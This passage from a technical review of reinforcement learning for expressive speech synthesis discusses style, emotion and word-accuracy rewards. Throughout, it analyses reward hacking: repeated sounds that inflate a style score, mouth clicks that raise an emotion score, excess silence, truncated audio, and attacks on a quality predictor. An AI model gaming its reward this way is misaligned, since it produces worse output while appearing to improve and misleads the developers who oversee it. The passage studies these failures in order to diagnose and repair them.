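MCLP = (1/N) Σ_k log P(z_k | script, generated reading, script, z_1 … z_(k−1)).

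Here z_1 to z_N are the actor's tokens. If the actor and the generated reading both sound weary, the reading makes the actor's tokens more probable. A score of −4.6 means a typical probability of about 1% per token.

The formula includes the script twice to hold the words constant, so that differences in the score mainly reflect style. This assumes that the generated reading follows the script, which the formula does not check. The scoring model already receives the words of the actor's line as text, so a reading may help even if it conveys only the manner of delivery.

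Ren and colleagues checked MCLP against the ratings of 32 expert listeners. In pairs of samples, they counted how often the one with the higher MCLP also had the higher rating. When the two MCLP scores were almost equal, this happened about half the time, no better than chance. When they differed by more than 0.1, it happened over 80% of the time. So MCLP can separate readings that differ a lot in style, but a small difference in MCLP means little for any single pair.

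Another of their tests, on recordings of English and Mandarin video game characters, supports the same conclusion but also suggests that MCLP responds to more than style. As expected of a style score, synthetic readings scored higher when the TTS system had copied its voice from the target recording than when it had copied from the speaker's previous line. However, a recording scored −0.79 when it served as its own hint, and −2.28 after the team had rebuilt it from its speech tokens. Rebuilding should leave the style largely intact, so much of that drop probably comes from changes in finer acoustic detail.

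### Training on the style score alone

A score can agree with listeners on ordinary samples and still fail as a training target, because training seeks out the samples where the two disagree. Starting from their model after SFT, Ren and colleagues ran GRPO for 1,000 updates, with eight readings per prompt. Their full reward combined MCLP with a penalty on CER and gave nothing to readings above a CER limit. For comparison, they trained another version on MCLP alone. These are the results on 900 test scenes when the models could hear the earlier dialogue:

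| Training | CER (%) | MCLP | Emotion similarity | MOS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 3.33 | −4.725 | 0.901 | 3.178 |
| MCLP and CER | 1.13 | −4.636 | 0.917 | 3.576 |
| MCLP alone | 61.14 | −4.590 | 0.914 | 1.145 |

The model trained on MCLP alone had the best style score but by far the worst speech. Its outputs ended in a fixed pattern of repeated sounds. It still outperformed the SFT model on every automatic measure except CER. Its similarity to the real speaker's voice rose from 0.664 to 0.677, and neither this measure nor emotion similarity revealed the collapse.

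For the MOS, 48 annotators judged 30 cases, ten of which had no earlier dialogue, on a scale from 0.5 to 5. Although they were rating style rather than sound quality, they scored the style-only model 2.4 points below the full system, with a margin of error of about 0.06 on each score. They may have been unable to hear a character in garbled lines, or they may have marked the lines down for being garbled. In either case, the loss of words did not produce a style that people could hear.

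The gain in MCLP was also small. The gap between the two reward-trained versions was 0.046, which makes each of the actor's tokens about 5% more probable. The gap may well be real, because an average over 900 scenes is steadier than a comparison of one pair of readings, but it is less than half the difference at which MCLP reliably matched listeners' judgements of individual readings.

It is less clear how many of the intended words survived before the repetition began. Ren and colleagues describe the output as linguistically meaningless, but the CER can count repeated sounds as well as missing words, and they don't separate insertions from other errors.

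They also don't explain why repetition raises the reward. The formula partly explains this, since it averages over the actor's tokens only. Extra sounds at the end of the generated reading therefore don't directly lower the average, however long they last, and they are closer than the rest of the reading to the tokens that the scoring model must predict. *Edit Content, Preserve Acoustics* raised the concern that repetition is itself easy to predict, whereas under MCLP it must somehow make another recording easier to predict. Both rewards are average log-probabilities from a speech model, and neither requires the script to be audible.

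The KL penalty applied throughout, but β was only 0.001. In the train example, with β that low, a reward advantage of less than 0.005 would be enough for garbled readings to make up half the output. The figure doesn't carry over exactly, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which can enlarge small differences in reward and so weaken the penalty further.

Ren and colleagues report one result for each reward and no repeated runs, but random variation is unlikely to explain a rise from 1% to 61%. The pattern was the same without the earlier dialogue. CER was 59.7% for the version that never trained on CER and 1.6% for the full system, and emotion similarity was 0.910 for both. The test recogniser comes from the same family as the one used in the reward, which could make the full system look slightly better but can't explain why the other version failed.

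### Pitch, loudness and voice similarity

Xie, Li and colleagues (2026), in *VoiceTTA*, used much simpler rewards than MCLP and dropped the KL penalty. They wanted to help a TTS system imitate unusual voices, such as slurred, heavily accented or children's speech, from a few seconds of recording. The system, F5-TTS, generates spectrograms by flow matching and has no speech tokens. Xie and colleagues left its weights unchanged and trained four short vectors placed in front of its input, with a new set for each test sample. Training took 50 GRPO updates, with four readings in each. They considered the KL penalty unnecessary because they were changing so little.

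One reward compares the pitch variation of the generated speech with that of the recording, using the coefficient of variation (the standard deviation of the pitch divided by its mean). If the recorded speaker averages 200 hertz with a standard deviation of 40, the coefficient is 0.2. Any output with the same coefficient earns the maximum reward, even if it is humming rather than the script. A similar reward compares variation in loudness, and another compares speaker embeddings. Only the remaining reward, which uses the word error rate (WER) from the speech recogniser Whisper, involves the words. It has the largest weight in the full system.

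| Rewards | WER (%) | Speaker similarity |
|---|---|---|
| None (F5-TTS before adaptation) | 3.19 | 0.57 |
| Pitch | 7.62 | 0.53 |
| Loudness | 7.76 | 0.51 |
| Speaker | 6.58 | 0.62 |
| Pitch, loudness and speaker | 7.04 | 0.67 |
| WER | 3.10 | 0.43 |
| All four | 3.12 | 0.64 |

Every version without the word reward made at least twice as many word errors as the unadapted model. Adding the word reward returned the WER to its starting level but lowered speaker similarity by 0.03. When WER was the only reward, speaker similarity fell well below its starting point because the reward left out the voice. The pitch and loudness rewards, used on their own, more than doubled the errors and also made the voice less like the target.

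The damage is far milder than in the role-play study, which trained a whole model for 1,000 updates. Shorter training and fewer trainable parameters probably limited how far the speech could drift here, though the two experiments differ in too many other ways to be sure. In both experiments, a word reward almost entirely prevented the damage.

Xie and colleagues used Whisper for both the reward and the test. This may have helped the versions trained on WER, but the unadapted model was never trained on WER and still made less than half as many errors as the style-only versions. A bigger gap in the evidence is that nobody listened to the versions in this comparison. The style-only version's extra similarity was measured by a speaker recognition model, and people may not notice it.

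### Do words and emotion compete?

The explanation so far has been that the model isn't trained to preserve whatever the reward omits. Nie and colleagues propose a stronger explanation, which they call information conflict. They argue that because the same speech tokens carry both words and emotion, the gradients for the two goals conflict, and intensifying the emotion disrupts the sounds that carry the words.

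Write W for a measure of word accuracy and E for a measure of emotion, both as functions of the policy's parameters. A small training step of size η in the direction that most improves E changes W by approximately

η · (∇W · ∇E),

where ∇W and ∇E are the gradients. If the product of the gradients is negative, each step towards more emotion costs some word accuracy. If it is zero, a small step does no direct harm. The words can still deteriorate over thousands of steps, because errors accumulate and nothing pulls the policy back, but this would be neglect rather than conflict.

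If the two goals are independent, adding a word reward should preserve the words with little loss of emotion. If they conflict, a developer must accept less of one to get more of the other, unless some change to the system separates them. Nie and colleagues separate them with a reward model that extracts one set of tokens for content and another for style.

Their own results allow a rough test. They trained HPRO without its content-related objectives and, separately, without its emotion-related ones, then measured the finished audio. The third column below shows how well the speech matched the target recording's emotion from word to word, in terms of how positive, aroused and dominant it sounded.

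| Training | WER (%) | Word-level emotion match | Emotion similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 5.42 | 0.297 | 0.641 |
| HPRO, all objectives | 4.02 | 0.339 | 0.672 |
| Without content objectives | 13.61 | 0.285 | 0.584 |
| Without emotion objectives | 3.80 | 0.295 | 0.637 |

Without the content objectives, the WER more than tripled and the speech became less emotional by both measures. It was even less emotional than speech from the SFT model, which had no reward training. Nie and colleagues read the last two rows as an extreme trade-off between words and emotion, but if the content objectives had been holding the emotion back, removing them should have made the speech more emotional.

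The other ablation, which removes the emotion objectives, gives a better estimate of how much they reduce word accuracy. Adding them back to form the full system raised emotion similarity by 0.035 and WER by 0.22 percentage points. This is the direction expected from information conflict, but the increase in WER is too small to mean much. The full system also beat the SFT model on both word accuracy and emotion, so the two goals were compatible over at least that range. HPRO's separate tokens may have already removed most of the conflict, in which case these results can't show how large it was originally.

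The version without content objectives may have scored poorly on emotion for other reasons. It may have hacked its reward, raising the emotion score inside the reward model while the emotion in the audio faded. This is a guess, because Nie and colleagues don't report the internal score for that version. The emotion recogniser may also have been less accurate on garbled speech. Finally, the content objectives do more than check the words with a speech recogniser. In the full design, one of them keeps the generated speech close to the content features of the real recording, frame by frame. If that objective was among those removed, the version lost some of its general guidance on how to speak, so a drop in every measure would be unsurprising.

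The emotion measures may not be independent of the training either. Nie and colleagues computed them on finished audio with models outside HPRO, but describe the measures as consistent with the design of the rewards. Any resulting bias should favour a version trained mainly on emotion, so that version's low scores are harder to dismiss.

According to the paper, all the versions in this experiment trained on their full set of objectives from the start, but the figures for the complete system are identical to those for the final model, which added its objectives in three stages. If the two are the same model, the training schedule accounts for some of the differences between the complete system and the reduced versions. It can't account for much of the jump in WER, because the other reduced versions stayed below 5%.

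Measuring the angle between the two gradients would be a direct test, but Nie and colleagues do not report it. *WavAlign* (Chen, Ji and colleagues, 2026) reports a related measurement in spoken dialogue models, which generate text tokens for a reply alongside the speech tokens that voice it. The cosine of the angle between the gradients of the text-token loss and the speech-token loss averaged close to zero, with a wide spread, so updates for one were as likely to help the other as to harm it. Under preference training, the text gradients were also much larger than the speech gradients.

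This fits neglect better than conflict, but it does not rule out conflict in emotional TTS. Chen and colleagues compared text with speech, whereas information conflict is between words and emotion within the same speech tokens, where the gradients could still oppose each other.

### Replies in spoken dialogue

A spoken dialogue model both writes and speaks its replies, so a reward for delivery could lead it to pronounce a good reply badly or to write a worse one. A limited search of work from 2025 and 2026 turned up no study that rewarded a dialogue model for expressive delivery alone and then found that the content of its replies got worse. The closest evidence comes from rewards that combined delivery with content.

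For preference training, Chen and colleagues sampled eight spoken replies to each prompt. A judge model scored each reply from 1 to 5 for content and for delivery, and the average of the two scores determined the winning and losing replies. The table shows the results for VITA-Audio, a model that interleaves text and speech tokens. The knowledge and reasoning scores are for the text of the replies, while the expressiveness scores are for the audio.

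| Training | Knowledge and reasoning | Expressiveness |
|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 55.0 | 2.55 |
| DPO on all tokens | 35.1 | 1.22 |
| DPO on text tokens only | 54.4 | 2.56 |
| GRPO on all tokens | 55.4 | 2.43 |
| GRPO on text tokens only | 56.2 | 2.56 |

DPO on all tokens made both the replies and their delivery much worse. The score for empathy, one of the four parts of the expressiveness test, fell from 4.01 to 1.05. The losses were smaller with Kimi-Audio, a model that generates text and speech in parallel. Its knowledge and reasoning score fell from 69.1 to 61.8, and its expressiveness score fell from 2.56 to 1.70.

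Content supplied half of every score, so this reward did not leave out the words. Content probably decided more than half of the pairs, because in human ratings of VITA-Audio's replies its variance was nearly three times that of delivery. The damage seems to have come from applying the preferences to the speech tokens, since both averages barely changed when DPO changed only the text tokens.

Chen and colleagues suspect that the training signal for the speech tokens was mostly noise. When Gemini 2.5 Pro, their reward model for GRPO, ranked VITA-Audio's replies to the same prompt, its rankings correlated only weakly with people's on delivery (0.15, compared with 0.50 on content). Each preference also applies to every speech token in a reply, relevant or not. But noisy judgements can't be the only cause, because GRPO on all tokens did little harm to VITA-Audio and slightly improved Kimi-Audio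 on both measures. DPO's tendency to make preferred replies less probable along with rejected ones may have contributed.

In *Optimizing Conversational Quality in Spoken Dialogue Systems*, Arora, Tian and colleagues (2026) come closer to isolating emotion. Their model transcribes the user's speech, writes a reply and then speaks it. For the emotion preferences, they generated ten spoken versions of the same written reply. The winner was the version closest in emotion to what a person had said at that point in a real telephone conversation, and the loser was the furthest. Because both versions had the same text, these pairs could not directly favour a different reply, though they could favour a less accurate pronunciation of the text.

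The team first trained on a mixture of preferences for content, sound quality and intelligibility, then trained another version with the emotion pairs added. The WER, measured against the model's own written reply, was 1.0% without the emotion pairs and 1.7% with them, both far below the 6.1% from before preference training. A language model's rating of the replies barely changed, from 6.29 to 6.33 out of 10. The emotion pairs therefore made the pronunciation slightly less accurate at most, and left the content of the replies intact.

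Arora and colleagues also trained a version on the emotion pairs alone. This would be the most relevant experiment here, but their main results give only its emotional match, without its WER or a rating of its replies. When they ranked five systems by how closely each matched the human speaker's emotion, this version had the best average rank, 1.98, compared with 2.29 for the original model before preference training. The version trained on the full mixture, which included the same emotion pairs, ranked worse than the original model, at 3.00. Arora and colleagues suggest that the content preferences had steered it towards safe, generic replies, which give a speaker less to express.

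## Reward models that mistake noises and pauses for good speech

A reward for saying the right words can stop a model from departing from the script, but the emotion or style reward used with it may still be faulty. Nobody can write down exactly what makes speech sound angry or considerate, so developers train a reward model on examples. The reward model may learn a cue that accompanies the quality in recordings but is much easier to produce on its own. In one experiment, a speech model raised its emotion score with mouth clicks. In another, a model meant to speak clearly to older people filled its speech with silence.

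### Why reward models accept a substitute

An emotion classifier usually learns from labels that assign 100% to one emotion and 0% to the rest. Its loss on a recording is −log p, where p is the probability it gives to the labelled emotion, so the loss keeps falling as p approaches 1. Training therefore pushes the classifier towards near-certainty, even on recordings that people would call partly angry and partly frightened. A policy trained to maximise the classifier's score can keep gaining reward by exaggerating a cue long after the emotion is clear.

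A change with no emotional meaning to a listener can also move the classifier from "neutral" to "angry". Quality predictors have a similar weakness. *How Hackable Is Your Speech Quality Metric?* (2026) describes attacks on UTMOS, a neural network that predicts listeners' quality ratings. The attacks severely degrade clean speech while keeping the predicted rating at its original level.

The policy's outputs may also differ from anything in the reward model's training data. Ge, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *On the Emotion Understanding of Synthesized Speech*, trained an emotion recogniser, emotion2vec, on human recordings. They synthesised the same texts with the same emotions and discarded samples that did not express the emotion clearly. On one set of acted speech, accuracy was 99.6% on the human recordings but 15.3% on the synthetic versions, about chance for seven emotions. On another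 set, with four emotions, accuracy fell from 71.3% to 49.6%.

Ge and colleagues traced most of the problem to the stage where the language model predicts speech tokens, and much less to flow matching and the vocoder. DiffRO's reward model, which was trained on recorded speech, scores those same predicted tokens. The failure varies a lot between tests. In Gao and colleagues' experiment, another version of emotion2vec gave the intended label to 77% of CosyVoice 2's samples. Still, if a recogniser misses much of the clear emotion in synthetic speech, a rise in its score may reflect something other than emotion.

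In *The Limits of Reference-Free Speech Quality Metrics as Evaluators and Rewards*, Asonitis, Zuluaga Gomez and colleagues (2026) trained a TTS model using a single quality predictor as the reward. The predicted quality climbed towards its maximum, while scores from held-out evaluators and human listeners fell. An equally weighted mixture of several predictors was more resistant to this problem, probably because a trick that raises one predictor's score often doesn't raise the others.

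### Clicks and harsh plosives

In *RRPO*, Wang, Gao and colleagues (2025) trained CosyVoice 2 for emotion with DiffRO, which passes the reward model's gradient directly to the policy. The model began to produce unnatural mouth clicks and harsh plosives (the bursts of air in consonants such as "p" and "t"). They report that these sounds raised the reward while naturalness and pronunciation got worse. Two members of the team had also developed DiffRO, so a faulty implementation is an unlikely explanation.

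Their training data consisted of 10,000 Mandarin recordings by one male speaker, each labelled by a person as angry, happy, sad, surprised or fearful. Twenty native Mandarin speakers rated 50 utterances from each system, ten per emotion. They gave one score for emotional expression and one for naturalness, which included prosody and pronunciation. The table shows the average scores with 95% confidence intervals.

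| System | Emotion | Naturalness |
|---|---|---|
| CosyVoice 2 | 3.27 ± 0.09 | 3.65 ± 0.06 |
| SFT | 3.52 ± 0.06 | 3.72 ± 0.07 |
| DiffRO | 3.65 ± 0.11 | 3.61 ± 0.13 |
| RRPO | 3.78 ± 0.08 | 3.81 ± 0.09 |

DiffRO sounded more emotional than SFT but less natural, which Wang and colleagues take as a sign of reward hacking. However, the drop is only 0.11, and the intervals overlap (3.48 to 3.74 for DiffRO and 3.65 to 3.79 for SFT). If the ratings were independent, the difference would have to exceed about 0.15 to be convincing. The same listeners presumably heard all the systems, so comparing their ratings utterance by utterance might show whether the drop is real, but the paper doesn't include that comparison.

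RRPO, Wang and colleagues' remedy, scored 0.20 higher than DiffRO in naturalness, a difference large enough to take seriously, and 0.13 higher in emotion, which is borderline. Compared with SFT, RRPO clearly improved emotion, but its gain in naturalness could be due to chance.

There is less evidence for the clicks than for these scores. Wang and colleagues describe the sounds but don't count them or report how much reward they earned. They also don't report a WER for any system. The reward in their formulas contains only the emotion loss, so the trained systems may well drop words. DiffRO has no public official implementation, so others can't easily check how readily the clicks appear. Nie and colleagues had to simulate it for their comparison.

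### Three repairs to the reward model

RRPO trains the policy as DiffRO does but changes the reward model. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned its emotion classifier on the 10,000 labelled recordings with three additions, each targeting a different weakness.

Label smoothing targets overconfidence. It replaces the hard label y with

y′_k = (1 − ε) · y_k + ε / K,

where y_k is 1 for the correct emotion and 0 for the others, and K is the number of emotions. With ε = 0.1 and five emotions, the target becomes 92% for the correct emotion and 2% for each of the rest. The loss is now lowest at 92%, where it equals 0.39. At 99.9% it is 0.66, which is worse than the 0.54 for a classifier that is only 70% sure (if the other emotions share the remainder equally).

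RRPO's reward is the negative of this loss, so a policy loses reward if it makes the classifier too certain. This limits exaggeration, but a click that raises the probability of "angry" from 50% to 92% would still increase the reward.

Energy-adaptive mixup targets brittle boundaries by creating speech with mixed emotions. It cuts a stretch from one recording and lays it over part of another, covering at most half of it. The procedure draws a ratio r in decibels and scales the inserted stretch to an energy of

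E_i / 10^(r/10),

where E_i is the energy of the speech underneath. At r = 10, the insertion has a tenth of that energy. The loss then combines both recordings' labels:

L_emo = (1 − λ) · L(ŷ, y′_i) + λ · L(ŷ, y′_j).

Here ŷ is the classifier's prediction, y′_i is the smoothed label of the main recording and y′_j is that of the inserted one. The weight λ depends on the relative length and energy of the insertion. If a short, quiet stretch of sad speech is inserted into an angry recording and λ is 0.05, the target is 95% angry and 5% sad before smoothing. After training on many such examples, the classifier's prediction should change only slightly in response to a brief sound. However, the insertions are emotional speech, so the method provides no examples of clicks labelled as irrelevant.

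Adversarial training targets sensitivity to small changes. The reward model turns its input into an internal representation h before classifying it, and the method shifts h by

δ = ε_adv · ∇L_emo / ‖∇L_emo‖,

where ∇L_emo is the gradient of the loss with respect to h. The shift has a fixed length, ε_adv = 0.5, and points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest. For a small shift,

L_emo(h + δ) ≈ L_emo(h) + ε_adv · ‖∇L_emo‖.

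Wang and colleagues add half of the shifted loss to the ordinary one, so training favours a classifier with a small gradient. This suits DiffRO because the policy learns by following the reward model's gradient, and a flatter score gives the policy less to exploit. But the method protects only against small shifts in h, so it doesn't cover a click that the earlier layers turn into a large shift.

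### Better emotion recognition as evidence

Wang and colleagues tested the repairs by measuring how accurately the reward model recognised emotion in three standard speech datasets. Each row of the table adds one component to the row above.

| Reward model | IEMOCAP, English (%) | MER2023, Mandarin (%) | ESD, Mandarin (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiffRO's | 66.0 | 50.9 | 64.4 |
| + label smoothing | 66.8 | 51.4 | 72.8 |
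| + energy-adaptive mixup | 69.1 | 52.7 | 82.3 |
| + adversarial training | 68.0 | 54.8 | 81.7 |

Mixup helped on all three collections. Adversarial training raised accuracy on MER2023 but lowered it slightly on the other two. Wang and colleagues attribute the drop to a known trade-off between robustness and general accuracy.

The starting figure of 66.0% matches the figure Gao and colleagues reported for their original reward model, which learned emotion from labels generated by emotion2vec. If it is the same model, the label-smoothing row also includes the effect of fine-tuning on 10,000 recordings with human labels, so some of the eight-point gain on ESD may come from the better labels. No row shows fine-tuning without the repairs. The listening test includes only the complete RRPO system, so it cannot show which component reduced the clicks or whether human labels alone would have been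 enough.

The recognition scores are also indirect evidence of resistance to hacking. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a reward model that predicts well on its own data may not predict well on the outputs of a policy trained against it. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) argues that accuracy alone is not enough to judge a reward model, though it notes that more accurate models are usually harder to hack. RRPO's higher accuracy is therefore encouraging, but it was measured on collections of human speech rather than on the synthetic speech the policy produced.

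A more informative test would give both reward models the same clicking samples and check whether the repaired one scores them lower. RRPO also used the same recordings of one male speaker for SFT, the reward model and the policy. The test texts were new, but an evaluation in his voice would be unlikely to reveal whether the classifier had picked up quirks of his speech.

Nie and colleagues object that RRPO makes the reward more reliable without resolving the conflict they see between words and emotion.

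### Pauses for older listeners

The clearest measurements of a learned shortcut come from Han, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Imitation Learning for Elder-Facing Speech Synthesis*. They wanted a Cantonese voice that older people would find comfortable, but repeated listening tests tire older participants quickly, so they asked healthcare professionals to demonstrate how to speak instead. The professionals recorded 125 texts twice, once as they would speak to an older person and once like a newsreader. The recordings totalled an hour and a half, and 89 of the pairs were used for training.

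The reward model learned to score the elder-facing speech above the neutral speech. It passes a spectrogram through a frozen encoder that summarises prosody in 128 numbers, then converts these into a score r. Training uses the same Bradley–Terry preference model as DPO. A further step, equivalent to σ(r), maps the score to between 0 and 1.

Han and colleagues reward both pronunciation and style. Their pronunciation reward is 1 − tanh(3 · s), where s is the syllable error rate from a speech recogniser, so a reading with 10% errors earns 0.71. The total reward is the harmonic mean of the pronunciation reward P and the style reward Q, 2PQ / (P + Q), so a model can't easily make up for garbled words with good style. If Q is 1 and P is 0.2, the harmonic mean is 0.33, whereas the ordinary average would be 0.6.

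GRPO training started from the SFT model and used groups of four readings and a KL penalty of β = 0.1. The table gives averages per utterance, and the last column shows how much older listeners liked the speech.

| Speech | Silence (s) | Total length (s) | CER (%) | MOS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Professionals' recordings | 5.43 | 19.27 | 9.08 | 3.45 |
| Cantonese CosyVoice 2 | 3.39 | 14.52 | 7.52 | 2.53 |
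| SFT | 5.42 | 19.62 | 4.91 | 3.55 |
| GRPO, fixed reward model | 11.51 | 27.62 | 6.99 | 2.70 |
| GRPO, reward model updated, stage 1 | 5.95 | 20.60 | 4.38 | 3.54 |
| GRPO, reward model updated, stage 2 | 5.36 | 19.62 | 3.86 | 3.78 |

After SFT, the model already matched the professionals' pace almost exactly. GRPO with a fixed reward model then more than doubled the silence, which took up 42% of the audio, compared with 28% in the recordings. Listeners' ratings fell by 0.85, nearly back to the level of the model before any elder-facing training.

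Han and colleagues conclude that the model overemphasised the experts' slow speaking rate. In the training pairs, the experts spoke slowly and the newsreader versions were presumably faster, so a rule that more silence is always better would have ranked most pairs correctly. No pair contained speech with too much silence, so the reward model could not learn from the data when to penalise it.

In one illustrated example, the original reward model gave two generated readings scores of 3.496 and 3.67, but gave the professional's own recording only 2.668. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, these scores mean the generated readings had a 70% and a 73% chance of being more expert than the professional's recording. Generated speech scoring above real recordings is a useful general warning sign. Here it shows that the reward model was at fault, since the policy had raised the score as it was trained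 to do.

Despite the pronunciation reward, the CER rose two points above its level after SFT. In the role-play and voice-imitation experiments, by contrast, a word reward almost entirely protected the words. Han and colleagues don't explain the rise. GRPO trained the model on the texts of only 89 recordings, so the model may have kept its errors low on those texts but not on the 18 test texts. The recogniser may also be a cause, since it made more errors on the professionals' speech than on that of any of the models.

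The stopping rule probably made the problem worse. Training ended only when the average reward had failed to improve for 1,000 steps, so it continued as long as extra pauses kept raising the score.

### Updating the reward model during training

Han and colleagues' remedy is on-policy reward learning, which retrains the reward model on speech from the policy it is guiding. In the first stage, they repeat this cycle five times:

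1. Train the policy with GRPO and keep all the readings it produces.
2. Select readings with a syllable error rate below 15% and a style reward between the 10th and 90th percentiles.
3. Rank these readings below the professionals' recordings and above the negative examples, such as the newsreader versions.
4. Retrain the reward model on the enlarged dataset.

If the policy starts to add pauses, the reward model is soon trained on examples of speech with too many pauses, ranked below professional recordings, so a rule that more silence is better no longer fits the data. The retrained reward model did score the two generated readings below the professional's recording. Silence fell to 5.95 seconds and the CER to 4.38%, but the MOS of 3.54 was no better than after SFT.

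The ranking assumes that the professionals are always better than the policy. This is a safe assumption early on, but once the policy is as good as the professionals, the reward model must still learn to tell them apart. It can do so using any remaining difference, including one that listeners don't care about.

The second stage adds variety with 5,000 sentences that have no expert recording. After a round of GRPO, the team takes the readings with a syllable error rate of at most 10% and sorts them by error rate into bins four percentage points wide. In each bin with enough readings, they rank the readings by the current reward model's score and pick the ones at the bottom, the top and the three quartiles between. They assign these five steadily increasing target rewards, retrain the reward model on them along with the earlier data, and then train the policy once more. Because readings in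 the same bin have similar word accuracy, the ranking should mostly reflect style.

This stage produced the best MOS, 3.78, and the lowest CER. The reason is uncertain because the new rankings come from the reward model itself and would repeat any mistaken preference it still had. The extra sentences may also have helped by giving the policy more training data, and Han and colleagues did not test GRPO on those sentences with the reward model left unchanged.

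The listening panel had only eight people, aged 66 to 83, who each heard ten utterances per system. Han and colleagues report that stage 2 beat every other system at the 5% significance level after correcting for multiple comparisons. Ratings from eight listeners can reveal a fault as large as the one in the fixed-reward version, but they are weak evidence that the 0.23-point gain over SFT would hold for older Cantonese speakers in general.

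Research outside speech has also found a gap between the learned reward and the real goal. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) measured this gap by using a "gold-standard" reward model in place of human judgement. Retraining the learned reward model over several rounds narrowed the gap but did not close it, and the improvement levelled off after about three rounds.

Pauses can also be controlled by writing limits into the reward. *M5-TTS* (2026) measures the gap between each pair of neighbouring characters. An ordinary gap scores 1 if it is short enough, and a gap at punctuation scores 1 only if it falls between a minimum and a maximum. The pause reward is the average over all the gaps. A model gains nothing by stretching a pause beyond the limit, whereas the learned reward encouraged this. Because the reward is an average, one ten-second silence in a sentence with 40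 gaps lowers it only from 1 to 0.975. Silence after the last character isn't counted.

Fixed limits also require knowing the right pace, which depends on the material. Asonitis and colleagues tested how often listeners preferred the longer of two clips of the same text. With four commercial systems, listeners preferred the longer clip 52% of the time, about as often as they agreed with the best automatic predictor. In a collection that included many voice-cloning systems, whose longer clips tended to ramble, the figure was 37%. A reward model trained on one collection could learn a preference for length that is wrong for another.

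Training can also make speech too short. *Mitigating Hallucinations in LM-Based TTS Models via Distribution Alignment Using GFlowNets* (2025) reports a model that gained reward by abruptly shortening its token sequences, so that the audio stopped early. Sharpening the reward gradually during training and controlling the learning rate more carefully made the problem much rarer.

### When is a noise an expression?

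When CosyVoice 2 was trained with DiffRO, it learned to produce laughs, sobs and breaths, which Gao and colleagues counted as a gain in expressiveness. Wang and colleagues, working in the same Alibaba team with the same method, described clicks as reward hacking. In both cases, the policy learned to produce nonverbal sounds that raised an emotion score.

In one of Gao and colleagues' examples, the model reads a sentence saying that a quiet, comfortable library has opened in the neighbourhood. It produced a laugh with one emotion setting and an audible breath with another. A laugh would suit a friend sharing good news but sound odd in a public announcement. The instruction named only an emotion, not a sound, so the text and the label aren't enough to determine whether the laugh was appropriate.

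The type of sound also doesn't determine whether it is an error, because even a mouth noise is correct if the script asks for it. *The NVVSpeech Challenge 2026* (Xue, Cao and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition in which systems had to produce requested non-verbal sounds in Chinese and English. The 16 categories include laughs, sobs, breaths, hisses and lip-smacks. The scoring covers whether the requested sound occurs the right number of times and in the right place, and whether people can hear and recognise it.

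When a script marks non-verbal sounds with tags, errors in those sounds can be counted. Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Optimization for Non-Verbal Vocalization Synthesis*, treat a tag such as "laugh" as one more symbol when calculating the CER. A missing laugh counts as a deletion and an unrequested one as an insertion. They used this measure to choose pairs for DPO. On texts with one tag each, the error rate for the tags alone fell from 32.8% to 21.3%, and the ordinary CER fell from 2.74% to 2.09%.

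Accurate speech sounds aren't necessarily natural ones. Li and colleagues asked 11 volunteers to compare the SFT model with a version whose training also rewarded predicted quality. Leaving out ties, the volunteers preferred the new version for the accuracy of its sounds in 55.5% of cases. They were almost evenly split on the naturalness of the sounds, at 594 votes to 584. They were also split on overall naturalness, although an AI judge had rated the new version clearly higher.

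This approach also needs a recogniser that can identify the sounds. Li and colleagues' recogniser covers 18 kinds of sound, and a click outside that list might go uncounted. Breaths are hard to recognise even when they are on the list. Xue and colleagues examined two recognition systems by category, and breaths and gasps were among the four weakest categories for both systems in both languages.

If the script has no tags, one can ask whether people would make such a sound at that point. In *Speech LLMs That Breathe*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a language model on transcripts of real Mandarin speech to predict where non-verbal sounds occur. With suitable thresholds, it accepted 88.6% of genuine dialogues and rejected 91.3% of dialogues with sounds inserted at random.

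They then used the predictor in a GRPO reward for dialogue models, with several terms to guard against reward hacking. A sound that suits almost any context, such as a breath, receives half the reward of a more specific one. Other terms penalise too many or too few sounds and an unnatural mix of types. The share of appropriate sounds in one model's empathetic replies rose from 92.5% to 96.8%, but the same criteria had been used to filter the training data, so the increase partly measures how well the model learned to match the predictor's judgements. Because the predictor works on text, it can judge whether a sob belongs in a sentence, but not whether the audio contains a convincing sob or a burst of noise.

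For untagged emotional speech, editing the audio would be a more direct test. Researchers could remove the sound from the finished audio, re-encode both versions as tokens, and collect the reward model's scores and listeners' ratings for each. If removing a sob lowers both the reward and the listeners' emotion ratings, the sob helped convey the emotion. If removing a click lowers the reward but leaves the emotion ratings unchanged, or makes the speech sound more natural, the reward model was wrong to favour the click. Neither the DiffRO nor the RRPO paper reports such a comparison.

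Even a sound that passes this test could be overused. Suppose actors sob in one of every twenty sad lines and the trained model sobs in twelve. Listeners who hear one line at a time might approve of every sob, and only a count across many lines, compared with human recordings of similar material, would reveal the excess. Pauses in the elder-facing voice followed this pattern. Listeners liked the voice partly for its pauses when they totalled about five seconds per utterance, but at eleven seconds the model lost most of its gains.

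## Rewards for word accuracy and the loss of expression

A model trained with a reward that ignores word accuracy can stop producing the right words. The obvious remedy is to reward speech that a recogniser transcribes correctly, but if developers reward nothing else, the delivery can go flat. Recognisers make more mistakes on expressive speech, so a model can lower its error rate by speaking more plainly as well as by pronouncing the words better. When Ren and colleagues trained their role-play system on character error rate (CER) alone, CER fell to 0.78%, but listeners' ratings of its style fell from 3.18 to 2.33.

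### How a recogniser can favour a plain voice

A reward based only on error rates puts limited pressure on delivery. If a recogniser transcribes all eight readings in a GRPO group perfectly, they receive the same reward. Every advantage is then zero, so the model learns nothing from the group, whether the readings are lively or dull.

To get a finer signal, researchers add the recogniser's confidence in the correct text. The usual measure is the negative log-likelihood (NLL), the sum of −log p over the pieces of the script, where p is the probability that the recogniser gives to each piece. Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Group Relative Policy Optimization for Text-to-Speech with Large Language Models*, convert both measures to a scale from 0 to 1:

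U_c = 1 − tanh(3 · CER)

U_n = exp(−NLL / 3)

The reward is their weighted harmonic mean:

R = 1 / (0.6/U_c + 0.4/U_n).

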